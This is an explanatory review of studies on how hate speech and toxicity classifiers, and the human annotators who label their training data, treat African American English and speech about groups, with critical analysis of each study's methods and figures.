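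Comparing the five datasets does not solve this, because they differ in both their tweets and their annotators. The two oldest come closest to a controlled comparison, since they draw on the same collection. The ratio for sexism was 1.7 with the authors' labels and 2.0 with the activists' labels. Davidson and colleagues conclude that activists may have similar biases to academics and crowdworkers. However, the classifier trained on the activists' labels flagged far fewer tweets overall, so the gap fell from 3.5 to 1.1 percentage points. The activists also relabelled only 2,876 of the original tweets, and the rest of their dataset was new.

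Founta and colleagues drew most of their tweets at random, yet the classifier trained on their data had one of the largest gaps. This suggests that the annotators, nearly half of whom were in Venezuela, contributed to the gap. Founta and colleagues did not consider whether those workers understood English, and AAE in particular, well enough for the task. But they had also added negative tweets containing Hatebase terms, which probably supplied many of the abusive examples, so keywords may also have contributed.

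Davidson told Colorlines that the biases of the researchers and paid workers who label tweets may make them more likely to find a tweet offensive when it is in AAE. The 2019 data are consistent with that view but cannot be used to test it.

### Swear words and grammar

Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, examined which features of AAE the classifiers react to. They trained two versions of the language model BERT, one on the 2017 Davidson data and one on Founta and colleagues' data, and applied them to 50,000 tweets that the estimator rated at least 90% likely to be in AAE. They then replaced swear words in about 6,000 tweets with milder words of similar meaning, such as "man" for the n-word and "butt" for "ass".

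| Training data and class | All AAE tweets | Tweets with swear words | Same tweets, milder words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2017: hate speech | 0.9% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Davidson, 2017: offensive | 28.5% | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Founta: hateful | 5.4% | 27.9% | 5.5% |
| Founta: abusive | 19.9% | 67.8% | 51.0% |

Swear words clearly matter, but the first model still classified the edited tweets as offensive more than twice as often as AAE tweets in general. The editing had missed some swear words. In 78% of the 50 tweets checked, the substitution had removed every swear word and preserved the meaning. Other tweets were insults even without the swear word, such as one that mocked "Brittany dry butt".

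The size of the effect is uncertain. Bose, Pandey and Fund (2023) repeated this part of the study and also found that the models flagged censored tweets less often, but their results depended heavily on which replacement words they used. Harris and colleagues had not published their code, and the replication team could not recreate the original word list.

To test the effect of grammar, Harris and colleagues searched the tweets for phrases typical of AAE, such as "finna", "she be" and "don't never", which they grouped into four categories. The model trained on the 2017 Davidson data classified 25.4% to 28.7% of the tweets as offensive, depending on the category, close to the 28.5% for all AAE tweets. Harris and colleagues concluded that these grammatical features have little influence.

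The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. The tweets without these phrases were also in AAE, so if a model penalised the whole dialect, both figures would be high and the difference would still be small. The study had no white-aligned tweets for comparison. Its list of phrases also included "gonna" and "wanna", which are common in informal English generally, and a few phrases with the same swear words as the other experiment.

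Later work suggests that swearing and subject matter explain only part of the difference. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (2024) compared six scoring methods on text from Twitter, YouTube and two collections of spoken interviews, controlling statistically for grammar, word types and meaning. Most methods were biased, and speakers who used many AAE expressions could score as substantially more toxic than others talking about nearly the same subject.

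### Audits from 2025 and 2026

As late as October 2026, Sabadin and colleagues relied mainly on the 2019 studies for evidence on dialect. Few newer audits compare dialects on the systems that platforms use against hate speech. In one newer audit, Ghimire ran toxic-bert on 10,000 AAE tweets and 10,000 standard English tweets from the corpus that the 2019 team used. The largest gap was in the "identity hate" score, which averaged 0.046 for AAE and 0.005 for standard English. Ghimire calculated false positive rates by assuming that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, so this audit has the same weakness as the 2019 comparison.

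For commercial services, the evidence mostly concerns the words people use about groups. In five million queries to five services, including those of OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft, Hartmann and colleagues found that the services wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and content related to Black people. Some newer models can take the speaker into account. In *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations*, Davidson (2025) presented simulated social media posts to models and 1,854 people, varying the slur and the user's identity. The larger models largely agreed with the human participants, but biases related to demographics and wording remained, especially in smaller models. This partly answers the question about white and Black users of the n-word, but the experiment did not test whether the models treat AAE fairly when the writer's identity is unstated.

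Matched pairs can isolate dialect if the two versions differ in nothing else, but such pairs are hard to make. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) examined a set of pairs used in earlier audits. Crowdworkers had made the pairs by translating AAE tweets into standard English, but they were also instructed to change vocabulary and formality, so a difference in a model's responses might have nothing to do with dialect.

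*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) used matched pairs to test filters that screen requests to image generators for hate speech and for sexual, violent and other harmful content. A language model rewrote 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful prompts in AAE and four other varieties of English. NSFW-T, an openly available filter, flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard English and 32.4% of their AAE versions. It also flagged more of the harmful prompts in AAE (88.1%) than in standard English (71.6%), which would be expected if AAE wording raised its scores whether or not a prompt was harmful.

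OpenAI's Moderation API flagged almost no harmless prompts in either variety, but it caught only 26.9% of the harmful ones in AAE, compared with 30.0% in standard English.

Unfamiliar spelling does not explain the result for NSFW-T. The team added random typing errors to the standard prompts until, on a common measure of similarity in meaning, they differed from the originals about as much as the AAE versions did. The filter flagged almost the same share of harmless prompts as before. But no native speakers checked the translations, and some added slang as well as dialect. In one, a boy's "dynamic jump trick" on a skateboard became "a sick jump trick and stuff". The filter may have reacted to words like "sick", so the comparison does not separate the effect of grammar from that of word choice.

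Language models that answer requests can also be more lenient towards AAE. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that two small open models almost never refused instructions written in AAE, but refused more often when a user writing in standard English said he was Black. This does not contradict the results for hate speech classifiers, because refusing a request is a different task from classifying a post, but it makes assuming that every safety system penalises the dialect risky.

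Kim and colleagues also ran an experiment that was not possible with the 2019 team's five datasets. They trained a filter on prompts in standard English only and tested it on all six varieties. On average, its false positive rate in the other five differed from the rate in standard English by 11.5 percentage points, though the result varied widely between training runs. When 1% of the training prompts were in the other varieties, the difference fell to about 0.1 points. Each prompt kept its label in every variety, so the gap must have come from the choice of training examples rather than from the annotators. However, the filter trained with that 1% was almost perfectly accurate, which suggests that these prompts were much easier to classify than real tweets.

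## Tracing dialect bias to the labels: the 2019 annotation experiment

In a 2019 experiment, Sap and colleagues showed annotators the same tweets but told some of them the dialect of the tweet or the likely race of its author. Those annotators rated AAE tweets as less offensive than other annotators did. The experiment was the last part of a study that began with the labels in existing datasets and the classifiers trained on them. Kim and colleagues later did the reverse, changing the dialect and keeping the labels fixed.

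The study opens with an example from the linguist Arthur Spears. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. In AAE, "his ass" can mean "him", and speakers do not find the sentence toxic. An annotator who doesn't know the construction may well label the sentence offensive.

### Labels and estimated dialect

Sap and colleagues used the 2017 Davidson data and Founta and colleagues' data. They calculated the probability that each tweet was in AAE with Blodgett and colleagues' estimator, then measured how this probability correlated with each label. A negative correlation means the label was less common among tweets likely to be in AAE.

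| Dataset | Label | Correlation with estimated AAE |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2017 | Hate speech | −0.06 |
| Davidson, 2017 | Offensive | 0.42 |
| Davidson, 2017 | Neither | −0.41 |
| Founta, 2018 | Hateful | 0.14 |
| Founta, 2018 | Abusive | 0.35 |
| Founta, 2018 | Spam | −0.10 |
| Founta, 2018 | Normal | −0.31 |

To check whether a single word was responsible, the team removed all tweets containing a given word, recalculated the correlations, and repeated this for every word in the vocabulary. Only the correlation for "hateful" depended on one word, falling from 0.14 to 0.05 without tweets containing the reclaimed form of the n-word. Because the check removed words one at a time, several swear words together could still explain much of the remaining correlation.

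The way annotators labelled the n-word probably also explains why "hateful" correlates with AAE in Founta and colleagues' data while "hate speech" does not in the 2017 Davidson data. According to *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022), the Davidson annotators had detailed definitions and consistently labelled friendly uses of the n-word as "offensive". Founta and colleagues' annotators had looser instructions and labelled some similar tweets as "hateful".

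The correlations do not show that any of these labels are wrong. Davidson and colleagues noted that the keyword search over-represented AAE in the 2017 data. The search may also have brought in harmless tweets, most of them in white-aligned English. Hatebase includes "charlie", "bird" and "yankees", which are usually innocent, and Sap and colleagues found that a simple classifier treated these words as evidence against hate speech. If people who tweet about baseball write mainly in white-aligned English, the AAE tweets in the dataset would contain more swearing and the white-aligned tweets more mentions of the Yankees, so labels would correlate with dialect even if annotators had made no mistakes.

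### What the classifiers learned

The team next trained a neural network on each dataset, tested it on held-out tweets and calculated a false positive rate for each class. The rate for "offensive" is the share of tweets with any other label that the network classified as offensive.

| Training data | Class wrongly assigned | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2017 | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
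| Davidson, 2017 | Hate speech | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| Davidson, 2017 | Neither | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Founta, 2018 | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta, 2018 | Hateful | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Founta, 2018 | Normal | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The opposite error was more common for white-aligned tweets. Among tweets that annotators had labelled hateful, abusive or spam, the classifier trained on Founta and colleagues' data classified 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets as normal, compared with 4.2% of the AAE tweets.

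The classifier trained on the 2017 Davidson data was more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned ones (87.5%), even though it misclassified as offensive 46.3% of the AAE tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive. Because its errors of all kinds came to only 5.7% of the AAE tweets, those not labelled offensive can have made up at most about 12% of the total. Annotators had therefore labelled at least about 88% of the AAE test tweets offensive. A classifier that calls nearly everything in AAE offensive will score well on such a test set, so overall accuracy hides the problem. The 46.3% is a share of only the remaining tweets, some of which annotators had labelled as hate speech.

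The false positive rates also depend on the labels, which may themselves be biased. If the classifier copied annotators' mistakes, as in the worked example of biased labels, the actual false positive rate for AAE could be higher than 46.3%.

Sap and colleagues then ran both classifiers on two collections of tweets without abuse labels. One was Blodgett and colleagues' corpus, sorted by estimated dialect. The other contained 5.4 million tweets by 4,132 survey participants who had stated their race, including 3,184 white and 374 African American users. The figures below are the average probabilities that the classifiers gave to each class, not the shares of tweets they flagged.

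| Classifier and class | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets | African American authors | White authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2017: offensive | 38.7% | 18.5% | 20.0% | 13.5% |
| Founta, 2018: abusive | 24.6% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 7.4% |

The survey data are useful because they do not depend on the dialect estimator, which may exaggerate the gap. With self-reported race, the ratio for "offensive" falls from 2.1 to 1.5, as expected if many tweets by Black authors contain no AAE. The paper's summary says that AAE tweets and tweets by Black authors are "up to two times more likely to be labelled as offensive". That figure refers to these averages, so the labels come from classifiers, not people.

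### Telling annotators the dialect or the author's race

For the experiment, the team recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They selected 1,351 tweets from the two datasets, covering different dialects and labels, and collected five ratings of each tweet in every condition. Each condition had its own workers:

- 110 workers in the control condition saw only the tweet.
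- 143 workers also saw the tweet's estimated dialect, for example that an AI system thought it was in African American English.
- 81 workers instead read that the author was likely to be Black or African American, or of another race, as inferred from the dialect.

Psychologists call this kind of prompting *priming*. Workers said whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. The team counted "yes" as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. These are the results for AAE tweets:

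| Question | Condition | No | Maybe | Yes | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to anyone | Control | 32.3% | 25.1% | 42.5% | 0.55 |
| Offensive to anyone | Dialect | 44.1% | 22.7% | 33.1% | 0.44 |
| Offensive to anyone | Race | 41.4% | 28.4% | 30.1% | 0.44 |
| Offensive to you | Control | 60.6% | 12.5% | 26.9% | 0.33 |
| Offensive to you | Dialect | 64.0% | 12.8% | 23.2% | 0.30 |
| Offensive to you | Race | 67.0% | 15.0% | 18.0% | 0.25 |

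Both kinds of information significantly lowered the ratings for "offensive to anyone". For "offensive to you", only the drop in the race condition was significant.

Workers in all three conditions rated the same tweets, so differences in content can't explain why their ratings changed. The correlations and the classifier results compare different tweets, and there AAE tweets might have received more offensive labels because they contained more insults or swearing. In the experiment, the ratings changed because of information that annotators of the 2017 and 2018 datasets did not see, which is evidence that part of the bias comes from annotation.

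The team did not train a classifier on the new ratings, so it is unknown how much of the gap between 46.3% and 9.0% would have disappeared if they had. The ratings are also an imperfect substitute for the original labels. In the control condition, they correlated with the labels at 0.59 for the 2017 Davidson data but only 0.33 for Founta and colleagues' data.

### Why the ratings fell

In addition to the dialect or race, workers in both priming conditions read that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, and that the n-word and the suffix "-ass" are considered harmless in AAE or among Black people. The instructions in the race condition included examples with answers, and those by Black authors, one of which contained the n-word, were marked as not toxic. Workers also read that the researchers might limit their future work if their answers were very different from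 what the researchers were looking for.

Some workers may therefore have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Others may have learned something true about AAE, which is what annotator training would aim for. The experiment does not separate these effects from each other or from the effect of simply knowing a tweet's dialect. A cleaner design would give every worker the lesson on AAE and vary only the information about the tweet.

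Sap and colleagues also raise the possibility that people told an author is Black may soften their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. This would fit the finding that "offensive to you" ratings fell significantly only when workers read about the author's race. But the means in the dialect and race conditions, 0.30 and 0.25, are fairly close, and the team did not report a test of the difference.

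Three-quarters of the workers were white. That may resemble the workforce behind many datasets, but it means the experiment has no independent standard for judging their answers. If AAE speakers would have called 30% of these tweets offensive, the workers told about race were about right on average. If AAE speakers would have called 10% offensive, most of the bias remained. The published results also cover only AAE tweets, so we can't tell whether the instructions lowered ratings of white-aligned tweets by as much, which would mean the workers had simply become more lenient. They may also have excused real insults because the author was Black.

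Sap and colleagues do not say how workers were assigned to conditions. If workers chose their own tasks, the groups may have differed from the start. Workers in the race condition also averaged about 83 ratings each, and these ratings are not independent, because a worker who is easily offended tends to rate many tweets highly. Sap and colleagues describe an ordinary t-test without an adjustment for this, so their p-values probably understate the uncertainty. Still, a drop in "yes" answers from 42.5% to 33.1% or 30.1% is large, and it appeared in two separate groups of workers.

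Another weakness of priming as a practical remedy is that it requires an estimate of dialect or race, which can be wrong when based on a short tweet. Sap and colleagues let workers mark the AI system's prediction as mistaken, but workers unfamiliar with AAE may not notice the error. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of methods, lists priming among the remedies but calls it "a tricky task".

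### Black annotators and speakers of AAE

No direct replication of the experiment seems to exist. Researchers have more often changed who does the labelling. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues at Google and Jigsaw presented their work as a step beyond priming, because they recruited African American raters instead of asking other people to imagine an author's background. Each of 25,500 news comments received five ratings from a pool of African Americans, five from a pool of LGBTQ people and five from a control pool of people who were neither.

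The African American and control pools did not differ significantly in how toxic they rated the comments overall. African American raters had 1.4 times the control pool's odds of calling a comment a threat. Their odds were about 6% higher for identity attacks and 6% lower for insults. Even so, the two pools' average toxicity ratings differed by at least one point on a four-point scale for 12.4% of the individual comments. The control pool judged 7.2% of these comments toxic, compared with 4.5% for the African American pool.

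The raters had first passed a screening test by matching at least 75% of the researchers' answers. The test avoided ambiguous examples about the groups in the study, but it may still have made the pools of raters more alike. A bigger limitation for the question of dialect is that few of the comments are likely to have been in AAE. The team selected many of the comments because they mentioned African Americans or LGBTQ people.

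Other studies suggest that Black annotators are not consistently more lenient than others. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) found that Black participants rated the same comments as significantly more offensive than every other racial group did. In *ModelCitizens*, by Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), Black annotators rated machine-written posts about Black people as less toxic than people outside the group did. Across the eight groups in that study, group members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders underestimated harm more often when the posts were about Asians.

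These studies mostly concern speech about groups, but *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) tested AAE tweets and found no significant difference between white and Black annotators in how offensive they rated them. Recognising that "his ass" means "him" requires knowledge of AAE, which some Black annotators lack and some non-Black annotators have. Recruiting annotators by race alone may therefore do little to correct the labels.

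Few datasets allow a better test. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov wrote in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) that they knew of none with labels for both toxicity and AAE. The closest recent study is *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, which tested emotion classifiers against AAE speakers' judgments. It is relevant to toxicity labels because an annotator who mistakes friendly talk for anger may well also label it abusive.

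Three African American speakers of AAE and nine people who did not speak it labelled 875 tweets from Los Angeles. The speakers agreed with each other about anger more than the non-speakers did (0.71 versus 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They also found more of every emotion, except that the non-speakers saw more disgust in tweets with many AAE features. Profanity influenced the speakers' labels less than those of the non-speakers and the models.

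The AAE speakers found more anger overall, which complicates the simple idea that outsiders see anger where there is none. It also means that SpanEmo's 60% false positive rate for anger on AAE can't be due to annotators who were unusually reluctant to label anger. But that rate is measured against the labels of only one or two speakers per AAE-heavy tweet, and four of the study's twelve annotators were also its authors.

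### When Black annotators disagree

*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, April 2026) more closely resembles the priming experiment. Six Black annotators read about 100 posts containing the n-word. For each post, they said whether a moderation system should report it as hate speech, first supposing that the author was Black and then that the author was not. They chose to report fewer posts when they supposed the author was Black.

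Here the same people answered under both assumptions, so differences between groups of workers cannot explain the result. The annotators were Black, which makes fear of seeming prejudiced against Black authors a less likely explanation. But they could see that the questions differed only in the author's identity, and may have felt that their answers should differ too. The team recruited them through Black in AI, a network for Black AI researchers, and did not seek a representative sample.

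For each post, the team also compared the share of annotators who wanted it reported with Perspective's score for identity attacks. The scores were much closer to the annotators' judgments when annotators assumed the author was not Black. The average difference was 0.14 in that case and 0.42 when they assumed the author was Black. Every post containing the n-word scored at least 0.40. A service that scores posts from their text alone cannot match both sets of answers, and neither can a dataset with one label per post.

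The annotators also disagreed with one another. On a similar scale of agreement, they scored 0.17 on whether to report posts by a Black author and −0.06 on whether to report posts by other authors. The measure can be low when nearly everyone gives the same answer, so the negative score may partly reflect a shared view that most posts by other authors should be reported. That explanation is less likely for their score of −0.025 on whether the word was used in a reclaimed sense. Many of the posts gave too little context to tell how the word was meant.

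In November 2026, Chance and Chang's *Policy Over Purpose* tested eight language models and moderation systems, mostly from 2024, against these labels and similar ones for two other slurs. On the n-word, almost every system agreed with the majority of annotators less often than expected by chance, and the best, Llama 3, scored only 0.04. This is weaker evidence about the systems than it seems, because the annotators had hardly agreed with one another on the question. A firmer finding is that WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs.

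Chance and Chang also tried something like priming on the models by adding an explanation of reclaimed language to their instructions. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, scores how likely a text is to break a written policy. When the policy said that reclaimed language was allowed, the average score fell by 0.13 for posts that annotators considered reclaimed, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The model flagged fewer harmless posts, but it didn't get better at telling the two apart and became more likely to miss real abuse. The lesson about AAE may likewise have made Sap and colleagues' workers more lenient toward insulting tweets as well as harmless ones. Testing this would require repeating the 2019 experiment with tweets that AAE speakers had already sorted into the two groups.

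## How annotators' beliefs and stereotypes affect their labels

Black annotators often disagree with one another about the same post, so race explains only part of the variation in labels. Two studies looked for another explanation in annotators' beliefs. *Annotators with Attitudes*, whose lead author Maarten Sap also led the 2019 experiment, compares people's social and political attitudes with their ratings of posts in AAE and posts that express anti-Black views. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) studied only speech about groups, not speech by them, and asked whether people's opinion of a group affects how readily they label posts about it as hate speech.

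### Fifteen posts and seven attitudes

In the first of Sap's two new studies, 641 people in the United States rated 15 posts in the spring of 2021. Five posts expressed anti-Black views, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". Five were in AAE, and five contained swear words but were otherwise harmless, such as a complaint about mosquito bites. The team kept the categories separate to distinguish reactions to dialect from reactions to swearing, although one AAE post includes a respelled "bitch".

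Participants said how offensive each post was to them, how offensive it could be to anyone, and how racist it was. The team averaged the first two answers into one offensiveness score. Participants then answered questions about seven attitudes. One was racist beliefs, which the team measured with a psychology scale from 1986. Respondents say, for example, whether they agree that discrimination against racial minorities is no longer a problem in the United States.

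The table shows how each attitude, and political leaning, correlated with ratings of the anti-Black posts. All of these correlations are statistically significant.

| Attitude | What a high score means | Rated offensive | Rated racist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | Denies racial inequality or resents minorities' demands | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Harm of hate speech | Thinks offensive language harms minorities | 0.45 | 0.53 |
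| Free offensive speech | Opposes limits on offensive speech | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Altruism | Values equality and care for the weak | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Political leaning | Conservative | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| Empathy | Tends to share other people's feelings | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Traditionalism | Values obedience, elders and customs | −0.21 | −0.24 |
| Language purism | Thinks there is one correct English | −0.15 | −0.17 |

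A correlation of −0.57 is large for this kind of research, and means that scores for racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in annotators' ratings of how racist these posts were. The correlation may be this large partly because the posts and the scale express similar opinions, and people who agree with a post are unlikely to call it racist. For example, one post asks why there is no white history month, and one item on the scale says that the government and media show minorities more respect than they deserve.

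The annotators' own race mattered less. On average, Black participants rated the offensiveness of the anti-Black posts at 3.85 out of 5 and white participants rated it at 3.59, a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. The two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found the posts.

The second study was closer to ordinary labelling. In it, 173 annotators rated 571 posts, including 270 in AAE and 113 with anti-Black content. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post. To save time, annotators answered one question per attitude instead of a full scale. Those who scored higher on racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive and less racist. Political leaning had a clear effect in the first study but no significant effect on these posts in the second.

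### Ratings of posts in AAE

According to the paper's summary, conservatives and people with racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic, but the detailed results are less consistent. The first study reports correlations and the second reports regression coefficients, so their sizes cannot be compared across studies. "Borderline" marks results that just missed the usual threshold for significance, and a dash means no significant link.

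| Annotator trait | First study: offensive | First study: racist | Second study: offensive | Second study: racist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | – | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Racist beliefs | – | 0.09 | 0.13 (borderline) | – |
| Traditionalism | – | – | 0.14 | 0.11 (borderline) |
| Free offensive speech | – | – | – | 0.22 |
| Race, Black or white | – | – | – | – |

The only significant result for racist beliefs is a correlation of 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. The evidence on conservatives is better, but they rated AAE posts as more offensive only in the second study, where the AAE posts could also contain swear words and slurs. In the first study, conservatives objected more than liberals to the posts with swear words (a correlation of 0.17) but not to the AAE posts. Some of the difference in the second study may therefore be a reaction to swearing.

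Some annotators also rated ordinary AAE posts as racist, which is odd. The team suggests that some people consider any reference to race racist and hear AAE as a reference to race. The n-word is probably another reason, since conservatives in the second study rated posts containing its reclaimed form as much more racist than liberals did. But in the first study, liberals rated the AAE posts as significantly more racist than the posts with swear words and conservatives did not, so the pattern isn't purely partisan.

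The team had expected white annotators to find AAE more offensive than Black annotators did, but the difference was not significant in either study. In the first, it was 0.14 standard deviations, with a margin of error of roughly 0.23 in either direction because only about 83 participants were Black, so there could still be a modest gap. The team point out that Black Americans hold varied views of AAE and that many non-Black people now use it online. They compared annotators by race, not by whether they spoke AAE, so they could not test whether knowing the dialect affects how offensive annotators find it.

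### Whose ratings Perspective resembled

For the 571 posts in the second study, the team also collected Perspective's October 2021 toxicity scores. They split the annotators into high and low scorers on each attitude and checked which group's ratings correlated better with Perspective's scores. On anti-Black posts, the correlation was 0.29 for the racism ratings of annotators high in racist beliefs and 0.17 for those of the others, a borderline significant difference. On AAE posts, Perspective's scores correlated slightly better with white annotators' racism ratings than with Black annotators', which was also borderline significant. They correlated considerably better with women's racism ratings than with men's.

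The correlations do not show, as the team conclude, that Perspective seems to underestimate the toxicity of anti-Black posts in much the same way as people with racist beliefs. A correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, not whether either set is too low. If people low in racist beliefs rated nearly all the anti-Black posts as very racist, their ratings would vary little and would correlate weakly with any other set of scores, even one that was high for every post.

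Perspective was built to measure something closer to offensiveness than to racism, and the team found no significant difference for offensiveness on anti-Black posts. They also made 80 comparisons of this kind and reported those with a p-value below 0.1. Twenty met that threshold, when chance alone would produce about eight. Sap and his co-authors rightly call the analysis a pilot.

### Stereotypes about the groups that posts mention

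Davani and colleagues started from the Stereotype Content Model, a theory in social psychology in which people judge groups mainly by warmth (whether the group has good intentions) and competence (whether it can act on them). In American stereotypes, for example, elderly people are warm but not competent, and rich people are competent but cold.

The team recruited 1,228 American adults and kept the 857 who passed their quality checks, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans. Participants rated a typical member of each of eight groups: women, immigrants, Muslims, Jews, communists, liberals, African Americans and gay people. The warmth score combined ratings of friendliness, helpfulness and peacefulness, while the competence score was a single rating of intelligence on a scale from 1 to 8. Participants then labelled 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven for each group, as hate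 speech or not. The team defined hate speech for them as language intended to attack a group's dignity by inciting violence or hatred.

The team chose posts on which earlier annotators had disagreed, which they measured like this:

disagreement = (number of "hate" labels × number of "not hate" labels) ÷ number of possible pairs of annotators

The numerator is the number of annotator pairs who gave different labels. If two of three annotators choose "hate" and the third does not, two of the three possible pairs disagree, and the result is 0.67. If all three agree, it is 0.

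To compare how readily participants applied the hate label, the team used the Rasch model, which comes from psychological testing. Normally it uses right and wrong answers to estimate each person's ability and each question's difficulty. Davani and colleagues assumed that these posts had no correct labels, so they counted "hate" as 1 and "not hate" as 0 and reinterpreted the two quantities. Ability became a participant's tendency *t* to call posts hateful, and difficulty became *b*, how harmless a post seems:

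probability of a "hate" label = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*b* − *t*))

When *t* equals *b*, the probability is 50%. When *t* is one unit higher, it is 73%.

For each extra point of perceived competence, participants gave 3% more hate labels to posts mentioning the group. The effect is small, since someone who labelled three of the seven posts about a group as hateful at the lowest competence rating would be expected to label about 3.7 at the highest. Participants' tendency to label these posts as hate, as estimated by a Rasch model, rose by 0.07 per point, enough to raise a 50% probability of a hate label to just under 52%. Both analyses use the same information, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Everyone labelled the same seven posts about each group, and in that case the Rasch estimate depends only on how many of them a person labelled as hate.

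Participants also disagreed less with one another about groups they considered competent. The odds of disagreement were about 25% lower for each additional point of perceived competence. Both versions of the paper define this individual measure by the number of people who agreed with the participant, which is presumably a wording error, since it would reverse the finding. Perceived warmth had no significant effect on any of the three measures.

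The study suggests that people are slightly less alert to attacks on groups they look down on. It doesn't show that this is specific to race, because the analysis pools all eight groups. Some of the effect may come from partisans who think the other side is stupid and dismiss attacks on it, since the groups include liberals and communists and the annotators were evenly split between the parties. The posts were selected for mentioning groups, regardless of their authors' dialect, so the study also doesn't show how people judge AAE.

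### From trained annotators to classifiers

In their second study, Davani and colleagues used the full dataset from which they had taken the 56 posts, which contains 27,665 Gab posts labelled by 18 trained research assistants, with at least three labels per post. Nobody had asked these annotators about their stereotypes, so the team estimated the stereotypes common in society from word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. They measured how close the name of each group was to 192 words related to competence and 184 related to warmth. "Man" was closest to the competence words and "elder" to the warmth words.

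As in the first study, the research assistants agreed more about posts mentioning groups with high scores. But the majority were less likely to apply the hate label to posts about groups that scored high on competence, whereas participants in the first study had been more likely to. The team offer two explanations. The research assistants were mostly young, educated and liberal, and had been trained to think about the harm hate speech does to marginalised groups. Gab users may also attack those groups more often, in which case the labels could be correct. Settling this would require an independent judgement of the posts.

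In the third study, the team trained classifiers on a random 80% of the dataset, tested them on the rest, and repeated this 100 times. The 2021 version used only the language model BERT. The journal version, *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2023), added a related model called RoBERTa and a support vector machine, a simpler method that works from word frequencies.

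All three classifiers wrongly flagged posts more often when the groups mentioned scored low on warmth and competence. BERT flagged every harmless post that mentioned "bisexual" but only 3% of those that mentioned "Buddhist". But BERT and the support vector machine missed more hate speech against groups that scored low on competence, whereas RoBERTa missed more against groups that scored high.

The support vector machine does not start from a pretrained language model, so its false alarms must come from the training data, which could mean the posts or the labels. The mix of posts could be responsible even if every label were correct, as with "gay" in the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues studied. The 2021 version concludes that the classifiers' bias is partly rooted in annotators' stereotypes. However, the research did not measure the stereotypes of the people who labelled the training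 data, so that link remains a guess.

### How much annotators' demographics explain

In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) tried to measure how much annotators' backgrounds matter across four datasets of harmful language with more than 205,000 labels. Their statistical model gives every annotator and every post its own baseline, so a few unusually strict people in a group are less likely to be mistaken for a difference between groups. It also shrinks small, uncertain effects towards zero.

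In two of the four datasets, no characteristic of the annotators had a reliable effect by itself. One dataset's creators had reported demographic differences, and Maurer and colleagues suggest that they may not have found these because their analysis, unlike the earlier one, included a baseline for each annotator. Combinations of traits mattered more: in the other dataset, older liberals gave higher hate ratings than younger liberals, while older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives. These trends largely cancel out when age is considered alone.

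The same thing could happen with politics in a dataset that mixes AAE posts with anti-Black posts, if conservatives rate the AAE posts as more toxic and the anti-Black posts as less toxic than other annotators do. On other subjects, conservatives may be stricter overall. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found that annotators further to the right labelled slightly more posts about US elections as hate speech, with a correlation of about 0.14.

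Maurer and colleagues found only two characteristics that mattered in every sample they drew from a third dataset: whether annotators were fine with seeing the comment and whether they thought it should be removed. These answers are so close to the toxicity rating that they do little to explain it.

The text usually affects labels far more than the annotator does. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92% of the variation in sexism labels for tweets to differences between the tweets. The remaining 8% includes both the effects of annotators' demographics and unexplained variation. Ethnicity had a significant effect, but gender and age did not. These proportions depend on which tweets are chosen, since annotators are more likely to disagree about borderline cases.

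Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, studied contested texts, on which ratings fall into separate camps. They tested whether dividing annotators by a trait accounted for the camps better than dividing them at random into groups of the same sizes. Dividing them by ethnicity did so in three of four datasets. It did not in the data from *Annotators with Attitudes*, but this is weak evidence that race did not matter there, because the method requires at least three ratings from a group and Sap's team had planned to collect only two per post from Black annotators.

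The strength of the other three results is hard to judge, because the formula that Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos give for their measure contradicts their explanation of what its positive and negative values mean. In the two datasets with five or six annotators per text, they also found posts where no possible grouping of the annotators removed the division. They estimate that 20 annotators per text would be enough for a reliable analysis, but many datasets have three to five.

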